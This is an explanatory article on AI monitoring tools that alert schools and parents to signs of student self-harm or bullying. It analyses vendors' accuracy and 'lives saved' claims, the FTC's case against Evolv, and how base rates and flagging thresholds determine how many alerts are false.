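# Do AI monitoring tools for families and schools work as advertised?

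## What the products are and how an alert is produced

Student monitoring software scans what children write, search for and open on school accounts and devices, and notifies an adult when the content suggests self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence. American schools have bought more of it every year since 2013. Similar apps for parents scan a child's own phone, and some chatbots and social media services now send alerts to parents directly. All of these products depend on a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of content is to belong to a category such as self-harm. Schools also buy AI-writing detectors, which use classifiers to estimate whether a student's essay came from an AI model.

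### The kinds of product

Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly, Lightspeed Systems and ManagedMethods sell monitoring to American schools, but their products monitor different things. ManagedMethods covers a school's Google and Microsoft accounts. Gaggle covers those accounts and Canvas, a platform for assignments and course messages. GoGuardian's Beacon runs on school laptops and analyses searches, web pages, email and AI chat sites.

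Web filters stop pages from loading, while monitoring software draws a conclusion about a particular child's state of mind and sends it, with the child's name, to an adult. The U.S. Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that take certain federal internet funding to block obscene or harmful pages. Most schools had filtering software long before self-harm monitoring existed, according to Student Privacy Compass, a site of the think tank Future Privacy Forum.

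Family apps monitor children's activity and send alerts straight to parents, with no counsellor in between. Bark, which is also used in schools, gives them a basic version free and sells parents a fuller one. Chatbot companies that alert parents, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, score conversations on their own service and don't see what the child writes elsewhere.

AI-writing detectors and tools that look for fake images produce a score for a teacher to interpret. A counsellor can talk to the student and usually find out if a self-harm alert was mistaken, but a teacher has much less evidence to judge by when a student denies using AI on a flagged essay.

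*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) is the first detailed survey of the companies that sell these tools to schools. The researchers searched GovSpend, a database of US public purchasing records, and an index of education technology products, and found 169 candidate companies. They kept the 14 that monitor students online, tie alerts to individual students and market to schools. Between February and June 2024 they saved the content of these companies' websites, and two coders labelled each site separately before settling their differences.

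Twelve of the 14 companies advertised monitoring around the clock, wherever the student is. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, and the other four described an automated method without saying what it was. Six reported having a team of people who check the flags. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, offered to have their own staff respond to crises, which could include calling the police. Four gave each student a "wellness" or "risk" score. Only Bark published a price.

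The researchers point out that these counts describe marketing. At least one of them, the number of companies with human reviewers, looks too low. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but Gaggle's website describes two rounds of human review. The study also puts Securly in that group, but GoGuardian, a competitor, credits Securly with human review in a comparison table. The websites may have changed since 2024, or the coders may have missed a page.

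### One message, step by step

Suppose that a student types "I want to hurt myself" into a document on a school account at ten in the evening.

The software first needs access to the text. Of the 14 companies, seven get it through school-provided accounts, four through programs on school devices, three through browser extensions and three through a direct software connection to services such as Google's; several combine these methods. A product that scans school accounts will read a document stored in one even if the student wrote it on a home computer. It will usually not pick up the same words in a private messaging app on the student's own phone. This is the first source of misses (real cases that the software does not flag), and improving the classifier cannot remove it.

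Buyers can struggle to find out what a product monitors. Gaggle writes in one answer in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that it does not monitor web browsers, and in another that it monitors web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

Next the classifier scores the text. The simplest kind is a keyword list, which ignores context. A list containing "hurt me" will catch a child describing violence at home and also "That joke really hurt me", an example Gaggle uses to argue for human reviewers. EFF, a digital rights organisation, built a quiz from real GoGuardian data in which players guess which keyword made the software flag a page. The flagged pages include medical, news and history sites.

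Newer classifiers learn from examples. According to GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works*, people with experience of mental health risks label data, and the model learns to apply the same labels to new activity. Such a model can use the words around "hurt" to interpret it, but it also reflects the labellers' judgement. It can miss risks or flag harmless text when the language was rare in its training data, as new slang would be. Gaggle adds filters for local slang when a district reports some. For other languages, Gaggle says its reviewers use a translation service, which helps only after the software has flagged an item.

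The classifier gives each item a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software flags the item if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless items, and only a better classifier reduces both missed cases and false alarms. Schools that use Beacon help choose the threshold, since GoGuardian tells administrators to set a sensitivity level for each risk category. Two districts with the same product can therefore have quite different error rates, and a single published figure may not be accurate for either.

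What happens next depends on the seller. At Gaggle, an employee reads the flagged sentence and the text around it and discards it if it looks harmless. Otherwise, a second employee judges how serious it is. Gaggle emails the school about concerns that can wait and phones the school's emergency contact about urgent ones, even at ten in the evening. If three attempts fail and a child's life seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle asks the police for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the child is safe. Gaggle says this happens in about 0.41% of incidents, its word for items that it reports to an adult.

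In the 2020–21 school year, incidents made up about 0.0036% of Gaggle's cases. Gaggle does not define "cases", but the figure makes sense only as a share of everything scanned. For the ten billion items the company mentions for one school year, that would be about 360,000 incidents.

Human reviewers see only the messages that the classifier flags, so they can discard false flags but can't catch messages it missed. They can also discard a real flag by mistake. *Beyond the Classroom*, a Northwestern law journal article on Gaggle, reports critics' doubts about low-paid contract reviewers who must process hundreds of incidents an hour (300 an hour would allow twelve seconds each).

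Beacon would probably handle "I want to hurt myself" differently. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases*, a page of the product manual, sorts alerts into five types: active planning of self-harm, thoughts of suicide, self-harm, looking for help, and research about suicide. Only the first type can go to GoGuardian's reviewers, and only if the school has the round-the-clock service. The sentence fits the self-harm type better than active planning, so the alert would go to school staff without anyone at the company reading it. Notifications for that type are optional, and a school that has switched them off must find the alert in the dashboard.

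From here on, an alert means a flag that reaches a school, a parent or the police. A Beacon alert contains the student's name, the text, screenshots where available and half an hour of browsing history around the event. Someone at the school must then decide what it means. GoGuardian's *Investigate an Alert* tells staff to treat academic research, fiction and incidental content as potential false positives. Staff can mistakenly dismiss an alert about a child in danger or treat a short story as a threat. If nobody opens the alert email before Monday, the school has in practice missed it.

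A correct alert can still arrive late. Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, reports that researchers found ChatGPT failed to tell parents promptly about unsafe chats.

### Precision, recall and the two false alarm rates

Sellers and critics often mix up the four measures that describe these errors. The table sorts 100 invented messages by what they really were and what the software did.

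| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No real danger | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of scanned messages that are real cases, 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the software flags, 9 of 90, or 10%.

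The last two measures are the easiest to confuse. In the table, the false positive rate is 10%, but 9 of the 17 flags (53%) are wrong because harmless messages far outnumber the others. The base rate in a real school is far below 10%, which widens the gap between the two figures. Gaggle's product page, *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, has the headline "Less Than 1% False Positives" and does not state what the 1% is a percentage of.

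The same table can illustrate the effect of human review. If reviewers discard seven of the nine false flags and, by mistake, one of the eight real ones, nine alerts reach the school, seven of them real. Precision rises from 47% to 78%, but recall falls from 80% to 70%, and a seller who quotes only precision leaves out that loss.

All four measures also depend on who decides what counts as a real case. Beacon's category for students looking for help covers a teenager who searches for a hotline number, perhaps for a friend. GoGuardian could fairly call that alert correct because the software found what it was designed to find, but a school that counts only students in danger would call it a false alarm. A precision figure means little unless the seller says who judged the alerts and by what standard.

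Companies publish very little about how their products produce alerts. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, the university's summary of the 14-company study, reports that most of the firms offer little or no public information about their algorithms, their potential error rates or what they do about bias. Some of what companies do publish is confused. Blocksi, one of the 14, says on its site that scanned content "does not have false positives" because the AI has already flagged everything its reviewers receive. But a false positive is an item that the AI flagged and should not have.

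### How widely schools use them

The best recent figures come from *Hand in Hand*, an October 2025 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group critical of monitoring. The group surveyed nationally representative samples of 806 teachers, 1,030 high school students and 1,018 parents in summer 2025. In the surveys, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitors students' online activity. Only half of parents said the same, and another quarter were not sure. The teachers' figure has stayed at 88% or 89% for four school years.

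The survey, however, counts any technology that tracks when students log in, what is on their screens or what they search for, so a school is included even if its teachers only use the software to watch laptop screens during lessons. It is much less certain how many schools pay for self-harm alerts. As schools returned from the pandemic, Student Privacy Compass observed that most companies advertised how many customers they had for their general filtering or classroom products, not for self-harm detection.

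Among teachers at schools that use monitoring, 39% said it continues outside school hours and 29% said it extends to students' personal devices. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites a similar figure from another survey, 42%, for off-campus monitoring. The 39% and 42% figures are both well below the share of companies that advertise round-the-clock coverage (12 of 14). Some schools probably switch the feature off, and some teachers probably do not know it is on.

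Outside the United States, the figures come mostly from sellers. The British company Senso claims in *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* that more than 12,000 schools in 30 countries use its products, a count that covers its whole range, including safeguarding.

Most recently, monitoring tools have begun to scan students' conversations with AI. In September 2025, GoGuardian announced that Beacon could detect signs of self-harm in chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie (GoGuardian, 2025). *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports on Securly's own analysis of nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. About a fifth broke the districts' rules, and nearly all of those were attempts to get schoolwork done. Securly flagged about 2% of the interactions,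 more than 24,000, as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. One came from a student who wanted help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts.

Securly's rate for ordinary web searches was 0.4%, a fifth of its rate for AI chats. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search box. But Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the difference, and that the company had spent years refining its search system while its work on AI chats was brand new. A new classifier that flags more harmless messages would produce the same gap. Because the figures count flags and not confirmed cases, they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

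## What sellers claim and what would prove it

Monitoring companies typically publish large, exact numbers that are hard to interpret, such as Securly's count of 24,000 flagged AI chats. Sellers make four kinds of claim. They count activity ("situations detected"), quote accuracy rates, credit themselves with outcomes ("lives saved") and reprint praise from customers. To check a claim, a buyer has to restate it in a form that could turn out to be false. To do that, the buyer needs to know what one unit of the count is, how many children or messages it came from, who judged the cases and what the seller is comparing the result with.

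GoGuardian advertises Beacon as "AI-driven to drastically reduce false positives". A checkable version would read something like "In 2025 Beacon flagged X of every million harmless searches, and the previous version flagged Y, as judged by school counsellors." GoGuardian gives neither number. It does make a checkable claim about response time in its flyer *Proactive AI Detection for Student Well-being* (2026), which states that its reviewers need less than three and a half minutes on average to receive an active-planning alert, review it and start contacting the school. The claim specifies the event and the unit, and a footnote gives the source, an internal analysis from August 2020, so a buyer can see that the analysis is six years old.

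| Kind of claim | What is one unit? | Out of how many? | Who judged? | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of activity | An item, an episode or a child | Children covered and items scanned in a stated period | The classifier alone, or a person | An earlier period with the same scanning and threshold |
| Accuracy rate | Precision, recall or false positive rate, by name | Flags, real cases or harmless items | Someone who also looked at unflagged items | Another product on the same messages |
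| Outcome | A death, an attempt or an injury | Students covered | A hospital, coroner or counsellor | Similar students without the software |
| Testimonial | One event or one opinion | All customers, including those who left | The customer | What the school would have learned anyway |

### Bark: 5.6 million severe self-harm situations

Bark's sales page, *Parental controls reimagined*, lists 7.3 million children covered, 5.6 million "severe self-harm situations detected" and 8.8 million severe bullying situations. Bark does not define "situation" or "severe", or say what period the figures cover. They work out to 0.77 severe self-harm situations and 1.2 severe bullying situations per child. If each self-harm situation involved a different child, about three in four children covered by Bark would have been in severe danger of self-harm.

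Bark's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers family accounts, briefly explains its method. Its percentages represent users "who were sent alerts" when their child engaged with or encountered a subject. Yet under "Suicidal Ideation", the report says "Experienced by" 37% of tweens and 64% of teens. The teen figure means that Bark sent an alert in this category to the parents of 64% of the teens it monitors. The category ranges from texts about cutting to a draft suicide note. Violence alerts include graphic action in video games, and the bullying figure in the report's printed edition covers children who took part "as a bully, victim, or witness".

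These percentages include mild alerts, yet no more than 64% of teens had one. An average of 0.77 *severe* situations per child therefore probably comes from counting the same children repeatedly, adding up several years, or both.

Bark has used a much stricter definition elsewhere. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from Bark's school product. The researchers came from Bark and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They defined a severe alert as a student's statement indicating an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. Trained reviewers confirmed each alert and checked that it concerned the student and not someone else. Between July 2019 and May 2020 the researchers found 227 such students, while Bark's school tools covered more than five million children, or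 about one in 22,000.

The two figures should differ, because the family app reads private phones, the sales page may cover many years, and the researchers may have dropped students they could not match with similar classmates. But the gap is more than ten-thousandfold, and a looser meaning of "severe" on the sales page probably explains much of it. Bark (2026) promises schools "manual review of severe cases", but the company does not say on the sales page whether anyone reviewed the 5.6 million.

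These figures don't measure accuracy. A rate of 0.77 situations per child could come from a good classifier monitoring many distressed children or from a poor one that flags song lyrics. Bark could also raise the total by lowering its flagging threshold.

Counts also grow when software scans more material. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) reports a 30% rise in emergencies involving imminent suicide risk. Gaggle adjusts its incident rates for the number of students, but in December 2023 it added web monitoring, which by its own account uncovered 7,528 suicide-related emergencies that it would otherwise have missed. Some of the rise may therefore come from the new product rather than from a change among students.

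### Gaggle: 5,790 lives saved

According to Gaggle's infographic *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students*, the company issued 98,611 urgent alerts from 2018 to 2023, 43,579 of them about suicide or self-harm, and 5,790 student lives "were estimated to be saved". That estimate equals about 13% of the number of urgent suicide and self-harm alerts.

Yoegel (2017), in *Saving Students' Lives*, a post on Gaggle's blog, wrote that the company's own reviewers had started counting the lives they saved by warning schools of imminent suicide threats, and had reached 122 that school year. Railton (2019), on the same blog, gave 722 students for 2018–19, and an archived Gaggle home page, *A Proactive Approach to Suicide Prevention*, gave 927 for 2019–20. Gaggle's newest totals are 7,993 lives over all the years it has reported and 6,344 over the past five. The difference, 1,649, is exactly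 722 plus 927, so the totals appear to be yearly counts added together.

Gaggle's tally for 2020–21 was 1,408. According to a company spokeswoman in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021), the number came from district reports, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A student could therefore be counted because of a written plan alone, without anyone finding out what the school did or what the student would have done.

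Gaggle does not publish how many cases came with a district's report. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) stated that schools "do not share back to Gaggle any data or information about specific students." That sentence may refer only to formal records, because it comes from an answer about race and sexual orientation and the same letter retells districts' stories about individual children. Read literally, though, it would mean that most of the count rests on the written plans. Gaggle also worded the claim more carefully for the senators than for customers, writing, "We believe these calls resulted in at least 1,400 student lives saved."

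Gaggle covered 5.2 million students that same year, according to its advertisement in a buyers' guide from METAA (2022), so its claim amounts to 27 lives saved per 100,000 students. In its letter, Gaggle cites a CDC figure of over 6,000 suicides a year among Americans aged 12 to 24. Roughly 55 million Americans are that age, so the national rate is about 11 per 100,000. For the claim to be literally true, Gaggle's students, many of them younger than 12, would have died by suicide at more than twice that rate without Gaggle.

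Most of the 1,408 students would probably have survived without an alert, since many people who plan suicide never attempt it and most attempts are not fatal. But the number is easy to believe as a count of children in serious trouble. Sumner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 18.8% of US high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. Alerts may well have saved some of the 1,408, but we can't tell how many from the count.

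The yearly figure had fallen to 1,088 by 2024–25, while Gaggle's emergency phone calls rose from 20,085 to 26,855. Gaggle does not explain the change, which could reflect a stricter tally or more calls about less serious cases. Either way, a list of successes leaves out false alarms and misses, so it can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

EFF says Gaggle's figure of 5,790 rests on "shaky metrics they themselves designed", and the law journal article *Beyond the Classroom* calls the company's data self-reported and unverifiable. Outsiders can't inspect the cases, but the yearly figures add up, which suggests that Gaggle kept a real count under a misleading name rather than inventing the number. Its staff also have some reason to count generously. According to LA School Report, chief executive Jeff Patterson said his team talks about "lives saved" at every meeting.

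### GoGuardian: 18,623 students kept from harm

GoGuardian states on a sales page for Beacon that the product "has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020." In a footnote, the company makes a narrower claim, that Beacon alerted schools to 18,623 students "at risk of harm" between March 2020 and July 2024.

GoGuardian's headline gives a number of injuries prevented, but according to the footnote, it is the number of students GoGuardian told schools about. The two numbers would be equal only if every one of those students was really at risk and would have been physically harmed, the school intervened successfully every time, and nobody would have noticed without Beacon. An estimate would normally include a deduction for at least some of these assumptions, but GoGuardian's does not.

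GoGuardian has also dropped the word "estimated" in places. Its current product page lists "18,623 students prevented from physical harm" among its key numbers, and the 2026 flyer omits the word too. Both still present the figure as a total since March 2020, although the count stopped in July 2024.

GoGuardian does not say who decided that a student was at risk. The flyer reports more than 122,000 active-planning alerts in 2025 alone, of which the company escalated over 7,000. The 18,623 students average about 4,300 a year, fewer than either number, so GoGuardian must have filtered the alerts somehow, and a buyer would need to know how. GoGuardian also doesn't give the exact number of students covered, saying only that Beacon supports "millions of students". If it covers two million, the 18,623 are 0.9% of them over more than four years; if ten million, 0.2%. Neither percentage measures how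 many alerts were wrong. GoGuardian's only outcome claim with a comparison group is a 26% lower youth suicide rate in counties using Beacon, from a 2025 preprint.

### Accuracy rates and testimonials

Bark's best-documented accuracy figures are as hard to interpret as Gaggle's "Less Than 1% False Positives". Sumner and colleagues reported classification accuracy above 90% for all Bark's alerts and above 95% for severe suicide and self-harm alerts, but didn't define accuracy. The word usually means the share of all items, flagged and unflagged, that the software sorts correctly. Nearly all school messages are harmless, so software that never flagged anything would score above 99% on that measure. If the researchers meant that reviewers confirmed 95% of severe alerts, the figure is good, but it measures precision, which leaves out every case that Bark missed.

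Testimonials can prove that something happened at least once. The strongest in Gaggle's letter to the senators comes from Chris Taylor, principal of Keene High School. After an alert one Friday evening, he, his assistant principal and the police chief raced to the school for a paper copy of the parents' contact details, because the student database was down. They reached the mother, who had no idea anything was wrong, and she found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. Because the account comes from a named witness and describes specific events, it's good evidence that an alert can arrive in time, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

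Other testimonials are weaker evidence than they seem. Bark quotes a parent who was grateful for a self-harm alert about a son who had searched for a suicide hotline number for a friend. The alert led to a useful talk at home, but it was a false positive if Bark meant to identify children who are themselves at risk.

GoGuardian reports that the Neosho School District in Missouri once had youth suicide rates 30 times the national average, then had no suicides in four years while using its Beacon software and community programmes. The company does not give the number of deaths or students. In a district of 5,000 students with a typical rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 a year, there would be one suicide every two years on average, and about one four-year period in seven would pass without any by chance alone. Schools also tend to buy such software just after the worst period, when rates would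 probably fall anyway. The community programmes may have helped too.

Some sellers cite surveys as evidence. In Gaggle's *Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, 96% of Gaggle users said their platform helps keep students safe from suicide or self-harm, but so did 94% of people who used other products. GoGuardian's claim that "87% say students & communities are safer" comes from a 2024 market research survey of educators. Both surveys report the opinions of staff, who see the alerts but not the cases the software missed. When a *New York Times* reporter interviewed students, administrators and parents at a Missouri school, they told her that false alarms were common, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024). Students described flags for messages about hunting trips and for research on the Ku Klux Klan.

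### The evidence rule and the Evolv case

US law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time, even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC expects stronger evidence where a false claim could injure someone, and a company that cites tests must have them. Fine print may qualify a headline, but a headline that the fine print contradicts is still deceptive.

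The FTC applied this to school safety technology in November 2024, when it filed a complaint against Evolv Technologies, whose AI weapons scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, Evolv deceptively advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and produce fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The complaint alleges that the scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles but, in October 2022, missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing at a school. Officials then raised the sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate, though the FTC does not specify in its summary what the 50% is a share of. Evolv insisted that its product was not a metal detector, which the FTC called "solely a marketing distinction" in the complaint, as quoted by EFF.

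Evolv's settlement with the FTC, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from misrepresenting its detection ability, false alarm rates, test results or any other material aspect of performance, including its use of AI. It also lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted for the case, and *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count as one of "false and unsubstantiated claims".

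FTC commissioners Holyoak and Ferguson disagreed about the cancellation clause. Holyoak objected that it rewrote existing contracts, while Ferguson defended it as a way to stop Evolv from profiting from contracts it had won by misrepresentation. The FTC asked the federal district court in Massachusetts to enter the order, which both sides had signed (*Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*). In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about its product and testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). After the Evolv case, the FTC also acted against Workado over accuracy claims for its AI-writing detector.

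The order covers only Evolv, and because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. But monitoring companies are subject to the same rule. If the FTC asked GoGuardian to back up its "prevented from physical harm" claim, the published footnote would support only the claim that GoGuardian had notified schools. Before signing, districts can ask for the evidence themselves and write the seller's performance claims into the contract.

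### Why sellers publish no error rates

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* concludes that there is too little data to know how well these tools identify students at risk. Sellers hold much of the missing data and seldom explain why they don't publish it, but their statements suggest several possible reasons.

One claim is that human reviewers already prevent false alerts. Gaggle told the senators that its team is there to "ensure that false positive alerts are not sent", and Gaggle (2026) says that review makes its notifications "accurate and actionable". By the company's own count, reviewers read more than 8.7 million items in 2024–25, which led to 482,203 incidents, about one for every 18 items. If each incident began with one item, they discarded over 94% of what they read. But that reflects Gaggle's own judgement of its software. Schools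 are the ones who can judge how many of the 482,203 incidents were real, and Gaggle gives no figure for that.

A better reason is that sellers often don't learn how a case ended. A counsellor should not send a company a child's medical details. But a school could tell the seller whether each alert was real or mistaken without naming the child, and a sample of districts would be enough for an estimate. Gaggle has accepted reports from districts when counting lives saved, so it could collect reports of mistakes the same way.

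GoGuardian could publish a precision figure for each sensitivity level, which would answer a possible objection that a single figure would mislead because districts choose their own levels. Keeping the trigger phrases secret has some justification, since students who knew them could avoid them, but precision figures wouldn't reveal the phrases.

Gaggle told the senators that it retrains its models every four to eight weeks and tests each one on 25 million anonymised items that its staff have labelled as concerning or not relevant. It could therefore report precision, recall and a false positive rate. These results would have limits, since the labels are Gaggle's own and recall would look too high if the items came mostly from past flags. Buyers would still learn far more from them than from the figure "less than 1%".

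Sellers probably withhold error rates mainly for commercial reasons. A company that reported that four in ten of its alerts were wrong would look worse than a rival that published no figure, even if the rival's product made more mistakes. No seller gains by publishing first, so the pressure has to come from buyers. A large school district could require bidders to disclose their error rates and the totals used to calculate them.

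## Calculating how many alerts will be wrong

Suppose a bidder does disclose its recall and false positive rate. The district still can't work out how many alerts will be wrong without a third number, the base rate. If harmless messages outnumber real cases by 100,000 to one, a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand will produce about a hundred false flags for every real one. The exact relation is:

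precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign is the share of all scanned items that are real cases and get flagged. The part after it adds the share that are harmless but get flagged, so the result is the share of flags that are correct.

### An invented district

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, each student writes, searches for or opens 50 items on each of 180 school days, so the software scans 90 million items a year. If 900 of these are real cases, the base rate is 0.001%.

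With 90% recall, the classifier flags 810 of the 900. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 90,000 harmless items. Precision is 810 out of roughly 90,800, or 0.9%, even though the software sorted 99.9% of all items correctly. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, leaves about 900 false flags and raises precision to 47%, so more than half the flags are still wrong.

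*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools that predict violent reoffending, shows that at a base rate of 1%, a tool must be 99 times more likely to flag a real case than a harmless one before half its flags are right. By the same rule, the tool in the invented district would have to be about 100,000 times more likely. Nearly all the improvement has to come from a lower false positive rate, because perfect recall would add only 90 real flags to the 90,000 false ones.

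If human reviewers pass on 95% of the real flags and remove 90% of the false ones, the school receives about 770 real alerts and 9,000 false ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%. The reviewers also discard 40 real cases, which lowers recall from 90% to about 86%. With the better classifier, the same reviewers would raise precision to about 90%.

### Which inputs are realistic

RAND researchers wrote in an essay for Time that no studies had measured the false positives or false negatives of school monitoring products, so estimates have to come from the sellers' totals and from tests of similar classifiers.

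Gaggle reported scanning 6.9 billion items in 2024–25. Its reviewers read 8.7 million of them, or 0.13%, and discarded most. By the reviewers' judgement, the software wrongly flagged about 0.12% of harmless items, close to the 0.1% in the illustration.

The 50 items a day look too high for a product like Gaggle's. If the company still covered the 5.2 million students it advertised for 2020–21, it scanned about 1,300 items per student in a year, or seven per school day. The invented district would then have 13 million items, and if they included the same 900 real cases, precision would be about 6% before review and 37% after it. In Lawrence, Kansas, about two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts were nonissues, according to Futurism, which implies a precision close to that 37%. The match is partly luck, because the 900 is invented, but it suggests that the inputs are not wildly wrong. The lower precision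 at 50 items a day also shows how a product that starts scanning every web page can lose precision without its classifier getting any worse, because it adds millions of harmless items and perhaps few real cases.

Results look much better in laboratory tests. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter built by their employer, the health technology company Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter caught 891 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 others, so more than 99% of its flags were right. But the researchers calculated that if only 2% of messages were crises, only 72% of its flags would be right. At the invented district's base rate, the same error rates would produce about 700,000 false flags a year, and about one flag in 790 would be right.

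The table shows how strongly precision depends on the base rate. All the figures assume 90% recall.

| Share of items that are real cases | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (half-positive laboratory test) | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% (invented district) | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

In the first row the three classifiers look almost equally good, although the worst of them would flood a school with alerts.

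Researchers build test sets with an artificially high share of positives because, at a base rate of one in 100,000, they would otherwise have to label millions of messages to find a few dozen real cases. Recall and false positive rate do not depend on the share of positives, so they carry over to a school much better than precision does.

These error rates depend on which messages the researchers chose. Verily's harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell from a crisis. When Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter on 794 mental-health messages from another collection, it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones instead of 0.8%. The results for OpenAI's general moderation filter changed even more. It missed 58% of the 900 crises in Verily's set but only 12% of those in the other collection, while its false positive rate rose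 from 0.1% to 10%. School traffic falls between the two sets, since it is mostly worksheets and search results, with some essays on works that involve suicide, such as *Romeo and Juliet*.

Small tests also can't show that a false positive rate is tiny. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 900 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.33%. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless messages with no false flags. Gaggle's set of 25 million labelled items would probably be large enough, which makes the missing results more frustrating.

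The best check comes from a study of real conversations, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). It examined Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how an AI model had judged them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). The model had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, a false positive rate of 0.8%. Five of its 11 flags were therefore wrong, even though real cases were a thousand times more common than in the invented district.

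Ninety per cent recall is also optimistic. Ash has a separate safety classifier, trained on real usage. In a sample of 20,000 conversations, it flagged 456 of the suspected cases, and clinicians confirmed 80 others that it had missed. Even if all 456 were real, it caught no more than 85% of the real cases. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and the classifier did not flag it.

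Indirect language causes many of these misses. About 91% of Verily's crisis messages were explicit. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four chat models on conversations with people caring for relatives. The models picked up 18% to 58% of explicit crisis statements, but only 5% to 31% of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. The test had only 17 scenarios, and a dedicated classifier should do better because these models were taking part in the conversation rather than screening it. But a school whose students mostly hint would get lower recall than the seller's test suggests, and it would have to read a sample of unflagged messages to find out.

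The closest published tests for bullying alerts concern abusive comments, and their results look worse. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), 94% of the comments that GPT-4.1 flagged were abusive, but it missed over 40% of the abuse. About half of the test comments were abusive, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only one comment in a hundred were abusive, about 13% of flagged comments would be abusive. The newer *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Healthcare and Mental Health Through Early Cyberbullying Detection?* (2026) tested a bullying classifier on a single public dataset and cautions that the results may not carry over to other platforms.

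A false positive rate near 0.1% is plausible for a good commercial product, but 0.001% is lower than any rate measured in these tests. Sellers still need to prove they can achieve the 47% case, and a district shouldn't plan its staffing around it.

### Moving the threshold

The clearest published example of the trade-off comes from Cambium Assessment, a company that runs online school tests. It scans students' answers for signs of suicide, abuse or violence and sends the suspicious ones to trained reviewers. Ormerod, Patel and Wang (2023), in *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses*, estimate that about 120 in a million answers are truly alarming. The company sets its threshold based on the share of answers its reviewers can read. For each share, the researchers used a million typical answers to find the matching score, then counted how many of 1,000 confirmed alarming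 answers scored above it.

Combining their results with the 120 per million gives the following.

| Share of answers flagged | Flags per million answers | Real cases found | Real cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 115.6 | 4.4 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 117.1 | 2.9 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 119.0 | 1.0 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 119.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 4% | 40,000 | 119.9 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

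With each step down the table, it takes more extra flags to find one more real case. Doubling the flags from 500 to 1,000 finds about 1.6 more cases, or roughly 320 extra flags per additional case. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 finds about a third of a case more, or over 80,000 extra flags per additional case. A seller that advertises 99.9% recall could be describing the last row.

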